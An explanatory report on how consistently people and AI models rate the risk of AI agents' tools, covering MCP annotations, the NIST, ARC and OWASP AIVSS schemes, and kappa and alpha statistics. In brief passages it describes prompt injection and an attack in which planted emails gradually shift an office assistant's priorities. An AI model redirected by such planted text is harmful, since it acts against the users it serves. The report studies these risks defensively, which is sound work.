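# How reliably can the risk of an AI agent's tools and permissions be rated?

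## What does it mean to rate an agent's tool, and how is agreement measured?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are operations such as reading a file, running a program or sending a payment. An agent that makes a mistake may empty a folder or pay the wrong supplier, so developers and companies that use agents have begun to give each tool a risk level, often low, medium or high, and to write rules based on those levels. A low-risk tool might run unattended, while a high-risk one waits for a person's approval. Regulators also attach duties to risk levels.

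Such rules rest on the assumptions that a second competent person would give the same tool the same level, and that the level reflects the harm the tool can do. Researchers can check the first assumption with statistics that medicine and psychology have used since the 1960s. But first they need to be clear about what the person is rating, which is less obvious with agents than it sounds.

### Agents, tools and permissions

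*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, describes tools as functions that an agent calls to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change the outside world, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use, as estimated from downloads.

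All of these tools came from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are small programs that each package one or more tools. MCP is the common standard developers use to describe tools and offer them to agents. According to the protocol's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Under the MCP specification, a tool definition has a name, a schema for the tool's inputs and, optionally, a plain-language description and some notes on its behaviour. The model reads the definition and decides for itself when to call the tool. A person rating the tool may have little information beyond this definition.

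A permission is the authority to use a tool or reach certain data, and it can be narrower than the tool. An agent may have a tool that can email anyone but permission to email only colleagues. MCP servers can also show an agent only the tools its credentials allow. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, classifies permissions both by grade (read only, constrained write or write) and by whether the agent works with trusted or untrusted material.

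An AI office assistant that works for one employee might have tools to read the inbox, fetch a web page, send an email and delete a file. In Stein's terms, the first two are perception tools and the last two are action tools. Someone might first rate the perception tools as low risk, sending email as medium and deleting files as high. Most people could produce such ratings in a minute, but could also be persuaded to change them.

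### What exactly gets the rating

A rating of "high" for deleting a file could apply to the tool in general, across everyone who will ever use it, or to one call, meaning a single use with particular inputs. In MCP, a call names the tool and supplies its arguments, so software can inspect each call before it runs. An assistant can use the same tool to delete a temporary download or the only signed copy of a contract, and the same email tool to ask a colleague about lunch or send the customer list to a stranger. A rating of the tool has to cover all of these calls, so the rater must decide whether to go by the typical call or the worst one.

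Ratings can also apply to a set of tools. In March the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that a tool for searching email "isn't safe or dangerous on its own", because the danger depends on what else the agent can do. An assistant that can only read the inbox has no way to pass on what it reads, unless it is also given a tool that can send email.

The broadest type of rating covers a deployed agent's model, tools, permissions and instructions, as well as the people watching it. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy comes from how someone configures the system, not from its tools. A voice assistant such as Siri asks its user about most steps, whereas a coding agent can run through many steps on one prompt. The office assistant has the same four tools whether it shows a confirmation box before every deletion or tidies a shared drive overnight on its own, but the two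 deployments carry different risks.

Two raters can therefore disagree without either being wrong. If one pictures the overnight job and the other pictures the confirmation box, they are rating the tool under different conditions. The experts at the NIST workshop ran into this problem when they considered ways of classifying tools. According to the write-up, a classification by risk "will depend on deployment conditions", which a tool's definition does not contain.

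### Severity, likelihood and risk

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Official definitions mostly treat it as a combination of severity (how bad the harm would be if it happened) and likelihood (how probable the harm is). The EU AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of harm with its severity, and most versions in NIST's glossary entry *risk* make risk a function of adverse impact and likelihood. However, the NIST entry also lists variants from other NIST documents, one of which defines risk by the relative impact that an exploited flaw would have on a user's environment, without mentioning likelihood.

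The difference changes ratings. Imagine that one deletion in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the company $10,000, while one email in 50 goes to the wrong person and costs $500. The average loss is $10 a call for each tool. A rater who thinks in terms of expected loss will put them on the same level, and a rater who thinks about the worst outcome will put deletion higher. (Real raters almost never have such figures. They have a tool description and a feeling about how often things go wrong.)

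Likelihood is also harder to rate in advance than severity, because it depends on the model as well as the tool. A careful model may seldom delete the wrong file. Any model that reads web pages may encounter text that an attacker has planted to redirect it, which is called prompt injection, and how often that happens depends on which pages the employee asks for. Severity is somewhat easier to judge from the tool, though it also depends on whether the company keeps backups.

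### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if the same item gets the same rating each time, and valid if they track the harm they are meant to measure. Ten raters might all rate file deletion as low risk because they assume deleted files go to a recycle bin. Their ratings would be perfectly reliable, but wrong if the tool erases files permanently.

Agreement between raters does not prove that their ratings are valid, but disagreement limits how valid the ratings can be. When one rater says low and another says high about the same tool in the same setting, at least one of them is wrong. Checking validity directly requires comparing the ratings with outside evidence, such as incident records or tests in which someone attacks the agent. Agreement is much easier to measure, and studies report it far more often.

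Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different raters, and intra-rater reliability is one rater's agreement with themselves when they rate the same item again. People don't always answer consistently, even about plain facts of their own lives. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the statistician Martin Bland describes 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who answered the question "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" once on a questionnaire and once in an interview, and eight of them changed their answer.

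The distinction matters more now that AI models do much of the rating, because a model can easily repeat a rating many times, and consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a 2026 study of harmful behaviour in AI models, one model that scored answers gave 94% identical scores across three runs, but its agreement with a second model was only 0.627 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Other models agree with themselves less often. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested several on a benchmark of chatbot conversations, and the most consistent gave the same verdict in all three runs for just 61.3% of cases. Part of the contrast may come from the tasks, and part from temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, attributes between 38% and 100% of the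 variation between repeated runs to that setting. It also describes the models as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Averaging five ratings from the same model would not correct that kind of error.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same level. Its weakness is that raters can agree by luck, and they do so often when one level is much more common than the others. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that this difference could have been:

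κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items the raters agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every item, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose raters A and B sort 100 tools into low and high, with this result:

| | B says low | B says high | Total |
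|---|---|---|---|
| A says low | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| A says high | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 = 85 tools, so pₒ is 0.85. Chance agreement, pₑ, is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same totals but assigned the ratings at random. Both would say low for 0.87 × 0.88 = 0.766 of the tools and high for 0.13 × 0.12 = 0.016, so pₑ is about 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 using unrounded inputs. The raters' agreement is therefore less than a third of the way from chance to perfect, even though 0.85 looks high.

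The raters agree much less on which tools are high risk. A rated 13 tools high, and B agreed on only 5 of them. Between them they rated 20 different tools high, so they agreed on a quarter of those. If the company requires a person to approve every use of a high tool, then for 15 of the 100 tools, whether approval is required depends on which rater the company uses. The overall agreement of 85% almost completely hides this because it includes the 80 harmless tools that both rated low. A third rater who rated every tool low without reading the descriptions would agree with A on 87 tools, compared with B's 85, but the kappa for that rater and A would be 0. Bland gives a similar example, in which an observer who always answers "no" reaches 80% agreement with a colleague and a kappa of 0.

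Poor agreement can be hidden when high-risk items are rare, as they probably are in most catalogues of office tools. But kappa also falls as one category becomes rare, even if the raters stay just as good, which Bland says "causes grief for a lot of users". Bland's simple model of the effect assumes two raters who each have the same chance of being right about any item. If that chance is 90%, the raters agree on 82% of tools, however many are high-risk. Kappa is 0.64 if half the tools are truly high-risk, but only 0.25 if one in 20 is.

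The low kappa seems fair for risk ratings, although some users take it as a reason to distrust the statistic. The rare category is the one that triggers the rule, and when only one tool in 20 is dangerous, raters who are wrong one time in ten will raise more false alarms than true ones. But kappas from different studies are hard to compare, because the same raters will get a higher kappa on a sample with many dangerous tools than on an ordinary company's list. Reporting the full table of ratings avoids this problem, as does reporting agreement separately for each level. In the example, 160 of the 175 low ratings that A and B gave were matched by the other rater (91%), against 10 of the 25 high ratings (40%).

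Small samples also make estimates of agreement uncertain. By Bland's approximate formula, the 95% confidence interval for the 100-tool example runs from about 0 to 0.63. That range includes both agreement no better than chance and agreement that many textbooks would call good. Studies of agents often have fewer than 100 items. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for agents, raters sorted 25 threats by severity with an agreement of 0.80, and the confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

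### More levels and more raters

Most schemes have more than two levels, and the levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no defined distance between them. Plain kappa ignores the order, so if A rates the email tool medium and B rates it high, that counts as the same amount of disagreement as a split between low and high. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit when ratings are close. On a three-level scale, ratings one level apart get half credit with linear weights and three quarters with quadratic weights, which penalise the square of the distance.

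The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analyses the ratings of two neurologists who placed 149 patients on a four-level scale from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 patients (43%) and were one level apart on another 64. Unweighted kappa for their ratings is 0.21, linear weights raise it to 0.38, and quadratic weights to 0.52. One neurologist called 84 patients certain and the other only 44, so some of the disagreement came from a consistent difference in where each drew the line, which can't be seen from any of the three kappa values.

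The right weights for tool ratings depend on what action each risk level triggers. If medium and high both lead to the same confirmation box, a disagreement between them matters little, and weights that give it generous partial credit are reasonable. If only high requires approval, that disagreement matters as much as any other, and quadratic weights would overstate how well the raters agree.

Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to three or more raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If three of five raters call file deletion high and two call it medium, 4 of the 10 pairs agree, which is 40%. The average of these shares over all items replaces pₒ in the formula, and chance agreement is calculated from how often the raters as a group used each level. The usual form gives no partial credit for ratings that are close but different. In *Unjamming Deferrals*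 (2026), where three people scored a student-advice chatbot from 0 to 2, Fleiss' kappa was lower than a measure that accounts for the order of the scores, because the raters often split between neighbouring scores.

That other measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which studies of AI systems now use widely. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011) writes in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that the measure works for any number of raters and any sample size. It also allows missing ratings, such as when a rater unfamiliar with the payroll system skips the payroll tool. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For ordinal levels, the distance between two levels grows with the number of ratings that fall between them.

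Krippendorff works through an example with four observers, 12 items and seven missing values. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks. For the 100 tools, which have two risk levels and no missing ratings, alpha is 0.32, practically the same as kappa.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers usually describe these numbers in words taken from a few published scales. The best known is the one Landis and Koch drew up for their neurologists. Bland thinks Landis and Koch's label "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true, and prefers a version by the statistician Douglas Altman. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods for clinical tests, gives a stricter scale.

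| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | *Medical Diagnostic Tests* (cut-offs differ by 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.20 | slight | poor | none |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | fair | minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | moderate | weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | good | moderate |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect | very good | strong up to 0.90, then almost perfect |

A kappa of 0.70 is therefore "substantial", "good" or "moderate", depending on which scale an author cites. Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses Krippendorff's separate cut-offs for alpha, which treat 0.80 and above as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative and anything lower as unreliable.

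All of these bands are conventions, and none was made with agent tools in mind. Bland says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough for deciding which tools a security team reviews first, since the team will review the others later. It is harder to defend when the risk level alone decides whether an agent may delete files without asking.

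## What rating schemes exist for agent tools, and what do they ask of the rater?

Existing schemes differ in how much guesswork they require of the rater. Whether a tool can change a file is close to a matter of fact, but how much harm it could do inside a company the rater has never seen is largely a guess. The schemes also differ in who does the rating and in whether they rate a tool, a call, a flaw or a whole agent.

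### Hints from the tool's author

The simplest scheme is part of MCP. Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool's definition. A read-only tool changes nothing. A destructive tool deletes or overwrites things rather than only adding to them. An idempotent tool is safe to call again with the same inputs, and an open-world tool interacts with people or systems outside a closed domain.

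The client, the application that runs the agent, can use these hints to decide when to show a confirmation box. The hints are optional, and a tool without any is treated by default as destructive, unsafe to repeat, and able to change things and interact with outside systems. Many servers omit the hints, according to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these worst-case defaults.

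Answering these questions for the office assistant takes judgment, although they look factual. Deleting a file is clearly destructive. Sending an email only adds a message, so the tool's developer could fairly mark it as non-destructive, even though the email can't be recalled and may contain the customer list. The destructive hint records the kind of change a tool makes, which is a poor guide to the amount of harm. The open-world hint is even harder to set. One developer may see a company inbox as a closed system, while another points out that any stranger can write to it. The maintainers call this the hint most sensitive to deployment, because "external" can mean outside the corporate network or outside the local machine.

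A more serious problem is that the rater is also the tool's author, who may be careless or hostile. Someone can publish a tool marked read-only that deletes the user's files. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first reviewed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers entirely. The final version lets each client decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most clients treat every server the user installs as trusted.

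The maintainers advise developers to rely on network controls or sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) for any firm guarantee. Where those exist, a wrong hint leads to little more than a missing or unnecessary confirmation box. Five proposals for new or related annotations were open in March, including ones for secrets and sensitive data. The maintainers judge such proposals partly by whether a client would act differently because of the new hint, which would be a sensible test for any risk rating.

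### Sorting tools by function or occupation

Participants at the NIST workshop listed seven ways of classifying tools: by function, access, risk, reliability, modality (such as text or robot commands), ease of monitoring, and how much freedom the agent has in using them. The risk option combined several questions, including how severe the possible harms are, whether their effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. The write-up develops only the function and access options, and suggests that people with specific knowledge of a deployment could use these to build a risk classification.

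The functional version divides tools into perception, reasoning and action, and splits these into eleven types. A rater can usually classify a tool from its description alone, but can learn little from the type about the harm the tool could do. File operations count as "running code" whether the agent deletes a temporary download or a signed contract. To use the access version, the rater must also decide whether the agent works with trusted material. For the office assistant, the answer depends on how the rater sees the inbox, as it did with the open-world hint.

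Stein uses the same functional split and adds a measure of stakes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which predates AI agents. O\*NET scores each occupation from 0 to 100 using a survey question about how workers' decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Stein had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, match each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks, first choosing among 12 broad clusters and then among about 400 narrower ones. Each task is linked to an occupation, whose score determines the tool's stakes: low below 50, medium from 50 to 75 and high above 75.

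The rater decides what kind of work the tool supports, and the stakes score comes from answers that people who do that work have already given about consequences. Nobody judges how much harm the tool itself could do. This removes one source of disagreement, but the score applies to the whole occupation, so a tool that can place a $10 order for shares gets the same stakes as one that can place a $10 million order. Stein's example of a widely used low-stakes server is one that grades students in bulk, though some students might not consider the stakes low. Choosing the kind of work also takes judgment, and Stein found that matches to the narrower clusters and single tasks were less reliable than matches to the 12 broad clusters.

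### Levels for a tool, a call or a whole agent

Other schemes ask the rater directly about harm. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, assigned 6,108 tools to five levels:

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 1, safe | Read-only, with no side effects or sensitive access |
| 2, low | Minor reversible actions, or access to non-sensitive personal data |
| 3, medium | Access to sensitive data, or lasting changes |
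| 4, high | Irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions |
| 5, critical | Large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy |

These levels combine several scales, including how sensitive the data are, whether anyone can undo the action and how far the damage could spread. A tool can rate high on one scale and low on another. Reading the inbox has no side effects, which suggests level 1, but it exposes sensitive data, which is level 3, and a rater who imagines the whole inbox leaking might choose level 5. Deleting a file could be level 2 if the office has a recycle bin and level 4 if it doesn't, and the rater may not be able to tell which from the tool's description.

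Li and colleagues rated each tool from its name and description, without considering particular calls or environments. Three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) gave the first ratings. If all three agreed, the researchers kept that level. If the ratings were one level apart, they used the median, and they reviewed any wider split themselves. Ignoring calls makes sense for their purpose because their system chooses which tools an agent sees before it has made any calls. In the strictest version of the system, the final list contains at most one tool at level 3 or above, as long as enough other tools are available. The line between levels 2 and 3 therefore matters much more than the line between 4 and 5.

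Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead rates individual calls. Claude scored 998,481 calls from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. Claude could see the instructions and conversation around each call, which gave it a chance to distinguish an email about lunch from one containing the customer list. Anthropic's researchers set no fixed criteria for each level, relying on Claude's general judgment so that the scores could reflect considerations they hadn't thought of. They describe the scores as more useful for comparing actions than for interpreting any single action.

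The researchers then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, deploying bug fixes to live web applications 3.6, and trading cryptocurrency autonomously only 2.2. Stein, by contrast, gives financial transactions as a leading example of high-stakes actions. Both could be right, because the researchers' score describes single calls, some of them probably simulated, while Stein's describes an occupation. But a company that used the two schemes to decide which actions need approval would get different answers.

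The third option is to rate the whole agent. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), the rater scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as action authority, reversibility, data sensitivity and how many people a failure would affect ("blast radius"), and picks one of five autonomy levels. A 3 on any dimension, or the top autonomy level, puts the agent in the high-risk tier, where controls can include outside validation and reports to regulators. Liu and colleagues chose this rule because they believe no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one.

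ARC also averages the twelve scores, with a cut-off of 1.5 between low and medium risk. Under the published rules, this average never changes the tier, because it can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and a single 2 already rules out the low tier. An agent therefore counts as low-risk only if the rater gives it a 1 on all twelve dimensions, so one score that is too high puts a low-risk agent in too high a tier. Suppose an agent deserves twelve 1s, and a rater has a 5% chance of scoring each dimension too high. If these errors are independent, the rater will put the agent in the low tier only 54% of the time (0.95 to the power of 12).

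One of ARC's own examples shows that a single score can change an agent's risk tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, but rate a typical one as medium risk, with a 1 for action authority. Their rubric defines a 1 as "read-only or advisory" and a 3 as full authority to execute transactions. A rater who applied those definitions literally would choose 3, which would move the agent to the high-risk tier.

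### How AIVSS calculates a score

The most elaborate scheme is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Version 0.8 came out in March, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). AIVSS scores a particular vulnerability in a particular agent, and the agent's tools are only one of many inputs to the score.

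OWASP's calculation starts with a software flaw's score under CVSS 4.0, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale. OWASP assumes that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary flaws. A flaw that exposes a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor. To measure this amplification, the rater scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors.

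The table summarises OWASP's criteria and adds the scores that two raters, A and B, might give the office assistant. In this example, the assistant asks before deleting files but sends routine emails without approval.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical areas | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.5 | 1 |
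| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for look-ups | Plain language drives actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Fixed behaviour | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1 |
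| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs, "black box" reasoning | No way to trace why it acted | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex groups of agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can edit its own prompts or settings | Can alter its tools or run code | 0 | 0 |
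| Factor sum | | | | 4.0 | 6.5 |

A and B are half a point apart on five factors, and both can defend their choices. A treats routine email as non-critical, while B thinks writing to customers counts as acting on a live system. A sees one inbox as a narrow signal, and B sees it as most of what the company knows. They also disagree about whether the confirmation box is a strict guardrail. The logs record what the assistant did but not why, which fits the descriptions of both 0.5 and 1 for opacity. The assistant keeps no notes between sessions, but it can reread the same emails the next day, so A and B can also disagree about whether it has lasting memory.

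The score then takes four steps:

1. Risk gap = 10 − CVSS score
2. Uplift = risk gap × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
3. Raw score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor
4. AIVSS score = raw score rounded to the nearest tenth, with halves rounded up

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working attack or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, partly because attacks on agents are often ordinary sentences that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, with a default of 1. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

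Suppose an attacker sends the office assistant a series of emails that gradually change its priorities, until its answers become inaccurate. OWASP works through a similar attack on an online assistant and gives it a CVSS score of 2.1. If A and B both start from 2.1 and use the default multipliers, they get these results:

| Step | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk gap | 10 − 2.1 = 7.9 | 10 − 2.1 = 7.9 |
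| Uplift | 7.9 × 0.40 × 0.97 = 3.07 | 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 |
| Raw score | (2.1 + 3.07) × 1 = 5.17 | (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08 |
| AIVSS score | 5.2 (medium) | 7.1 (high) |

The severity band changes even though the raters agree completely about the underlying flaw. With the same two factor sums, one rater gets medium and the other high for any CVSS score from 1.8 to 5.0, both get high from 5.1 to 7.1, one gets high and the other critical from 7.2 to 8.2, and both get critical from 8.3 upwards. Disagreement about the factors moves the final score most when the CVSS score is low, because the uplift is a share of the remaining gap. Half a point on one factor changes the final score by 0.38 when the CVSS score is 2.1, but by only 0.03 when it is 9.4.

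OWASP's version of this example also has a factor sum of 6.5 and a final score of 7.1. OWASP gives a full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals during the attack. The rubric limits a full point to agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code, so a stricter rater might give 0.5. That would reduce the score to 6.7 and the severity to medium.

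The worked examples also leave it unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. The rubric defines them as characteristics of the agent, but several examples score a factor 0 because it played no part in the attack. In one, a compromised software library takes over the agent's computer, and language scores 0 because the attack doesn't use any. A rater who scored the agent itself might give language a 1.

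The mitigation factor can matter more than all ten amplification factors together. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which lowers the maximum from 10 to 6.7, so no flaw in a strongly protected agent can rate higher than medium. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out a critical rating. This step can take the final result well below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. The rater also has to decide where to count each protection. The office assistant's confirmation box could be counted three times, in its autonomy score, its non-determinism score and its mitigation factor. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

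### The trouble with arithmetic on labels

AIVSS turns words such as "partial" and "full" into numbers and adds them up. OWASP warns that the resulting scores are "not interval data", so a step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores across flaws, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. But it says the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful because it crosses a band boundary. When the CVSS score is 2.1, changing one factor by half a point moves the AIVSS score by almost that much.

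The same warning applies to the numbers that go into the formula, because "partial" doesn't necessarily mean exactly half of "full". An agent rated "partial" on six factors and "none" on the rest has a factor sum of 3.0, so it gets a larger uplift than an agent rated "full" on two factors and "none" on the rest, whose sum is 2.0. If "partial" were worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first agent's sum would be 1.8 and it would get the smaller uplift. The formula also gives every factor equal weight, so accepting instructions in plain language adds as much as controlling the company's cloud systems.

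Other schemes also do arithmetic on ratings. Anthropic averages its 1-to-10 scores within each group of calls. Li and colleagues use their five levels to train a model that predicts risk, and measure its errors as if the levels were evenly spaced. Multiplying ratings makes the assumptions matter even more. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 222 MCP servers for known types of weakness and scored each type by multiplying five numbers. Three stand for labels, such as 3 for a high likelihood of attack. The other two count the ways a weakness can arise and its possible consequences. For a weakness that lets users bypass authorisation, the values are 3, 3, 1, 5 and 3, which multiply to 135. If "medium" counts as 2, changing one likelihood from high to medium lowers the product by a third, to 90.

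Kumar and colleagues took the labels from public catalogues that describe weaknesses in general. On their final scale, the type of weakness behind prompt injection scores only 5 out of 100. They point out that the real danger depends on which tools and resources the server can reach, and the catalogues don't include that information.

The best-known criticism of this kind of scoring is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. A risk matrix is a table of likelihood against severity, with a risk level in each cell. Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can also give the larger of two risks the lower rating. If frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

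Suppose a company rates a tool's likelihood of failure as low if it is under 50% a year, and the severity of a failure as low if it would cost less than $5,000. A tool is low-risk if both are low, high-risk if both are high, and medium-risk otherwise.

| Tool | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | 40% | $3,500 | Low | $1,400 |
| Send an email | 60% | $1,500 | Medium | $900 |
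| Make a payment | 10% | $6,500 | Medium | $650 |

The tool with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating. If the company reviewed the medium-risk tools first, it would leave that tool until last and do worse than if it picked tools at random. Agents' tools may often fit this pattern, since it's probable that misdirected emails are common but do little damage, while disastrous payments are rare.

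The usual defence of these schemes is that a rough ranking is good enough when a team only needs to decide what to look at first. Anthropic's researchers make a similar case for their scores, and OWASP's advice to look at the band and ignore the decimals follows the same reasoning. The defence works well for tools that differ on every input. For example, any reasonable scheme will rate running commands on a company's main server as riskier than reading a public web page.

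A rough ranking, like modest agreement between raters, is harder to defend when the risk band alone determines whether a control applies. OWASP recommends that a committee combine the score with its own judgment before classifying an agent as high, moderate or low risk, which offers some protection. The AIVSS team is also helping to develop Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a decision-tree method in which the answers to a series of questions lead to an action. This would avoid the arithmetic, but two raters could still answer differently.

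### Which schemes have published tests of agreement

Only two of these eight schemes come with published figures for agreement between raters.

| Scheme | What gets the rating | Published agreement figures |
|---|---|---|
| MCP hints | A tool | None |
| NIST workshop | A tool | None |
| Stein | A tool or server | Yes, for function, breadth of access and type of work |
| Li and colleagues | A tool | Yes, between AI raters and against one human |
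| Anthropic | A call | None for the risk score in its main report |
| ARC | An agent | None |
| AIVSS | A flaw in an agent | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | A weakness, then a server | None |

Stein's figures mostly concern what a tool does. Only Li and colleagues report agreement on the risk level itself. Anthropic checked some of Claude's other labels by hand and found that Claude tended to overestimate how often a person was involved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret ARC's criteria differently and get different results.

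In December 2025, OWASP asked AIVSS contributors to rank its ten main types of risk by severity. The average scores covered only 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the ten as closely connected, but averages can also bunch together when respondents disagree, because their conflicting rankings cancel out. The contributors ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, but it has the lowest score in OWASP's ten worked examples.

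## How far do people and models agree when they rate agent tools?

People who label agent tools agree closely on some questions, such as whether a tool deletes anything, and much less on others, such as how much harm it could do. Only a handful of studies report agreement figures, nearly all from 2026. Most of the researchers needed labelled tools for another purpose and checked agreement along the way, so the samples are often small and the rubrics differ.

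### Three models, one person and five risk levels

In the largest exercise, Li and colleagues had three AI models rate 6,108 tools on a five-level scale, using the same prompt for each model. The tools came from two public collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools, and the results differ sharply between the two collections.

| | UltraTool | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2,032 | 4,076 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.523 | 0.856 |
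| All three models agree | 928 (45.7%) | 3,440 (84.4%) |
| Ratings one level apart | 767 (37.7%) | 196 (4.8%) |
| Ratings two or more levels apart | 337 (16.6%) | 440 (10.8%) |
| Final label at level 3 or above | 275 (13.5%) | 72 (1.8%) |

By Krippendorff's usual cut-offs, the same three raters are reliable on Seal-Tools but unreliable on UltraTool. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool descriptions, which are standardised in Seal-Tools and often more abstract in UltraTool, where the tools are also more varied. If they are right, agreement depends partly on how the descriptions are written.

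Despite the high alpha for Seal-Tools, the models disagreed a good deal about the riskier tools. Their ratings were two or more levels apart for 440 tools, so at least one model must have rated each of those tools level 3 or higher. Only 72 tools in the whole collection ended up at level 3 or above, so the researchers who reviewed these splits must have settled at least 368 of them at level 1 or 2. The strictest version of their system starts to hold tools back at level 3, so the models probably disagreed about most of the tools that at least one of them rated high enough to be held back.

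Part of the explanation may be that ordinal alpha calculates the distance between levels from the number of ratings at each level. Almost every Seal-Tools tool ended up at level 1 or 2. If the models' own ratings were spread in the same way, a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 would count about nine times as heavily as one between levels 2 and 4. A company whose rule begins at level 3 would need the opposite weighting, because only the disagreement between levels 2 and 4 affects whether the rule applies.

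Li and colleagues then asked a researcher with experience of agents to rate 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing the labels. The researcher matched the final label exactly on 60% of the tools and came within one level on 77.3%. Kappa was 0.362, even with quadratic weights, which count small disagreements less. In most of the larger disagreements, the researcher gave a higher risk rating to a tool whose access to personal, financial or health data was vaguely described. The office assistant's tool for reading the inbox has this problem, since "reads messages" could mean lunch plans or medical letters.

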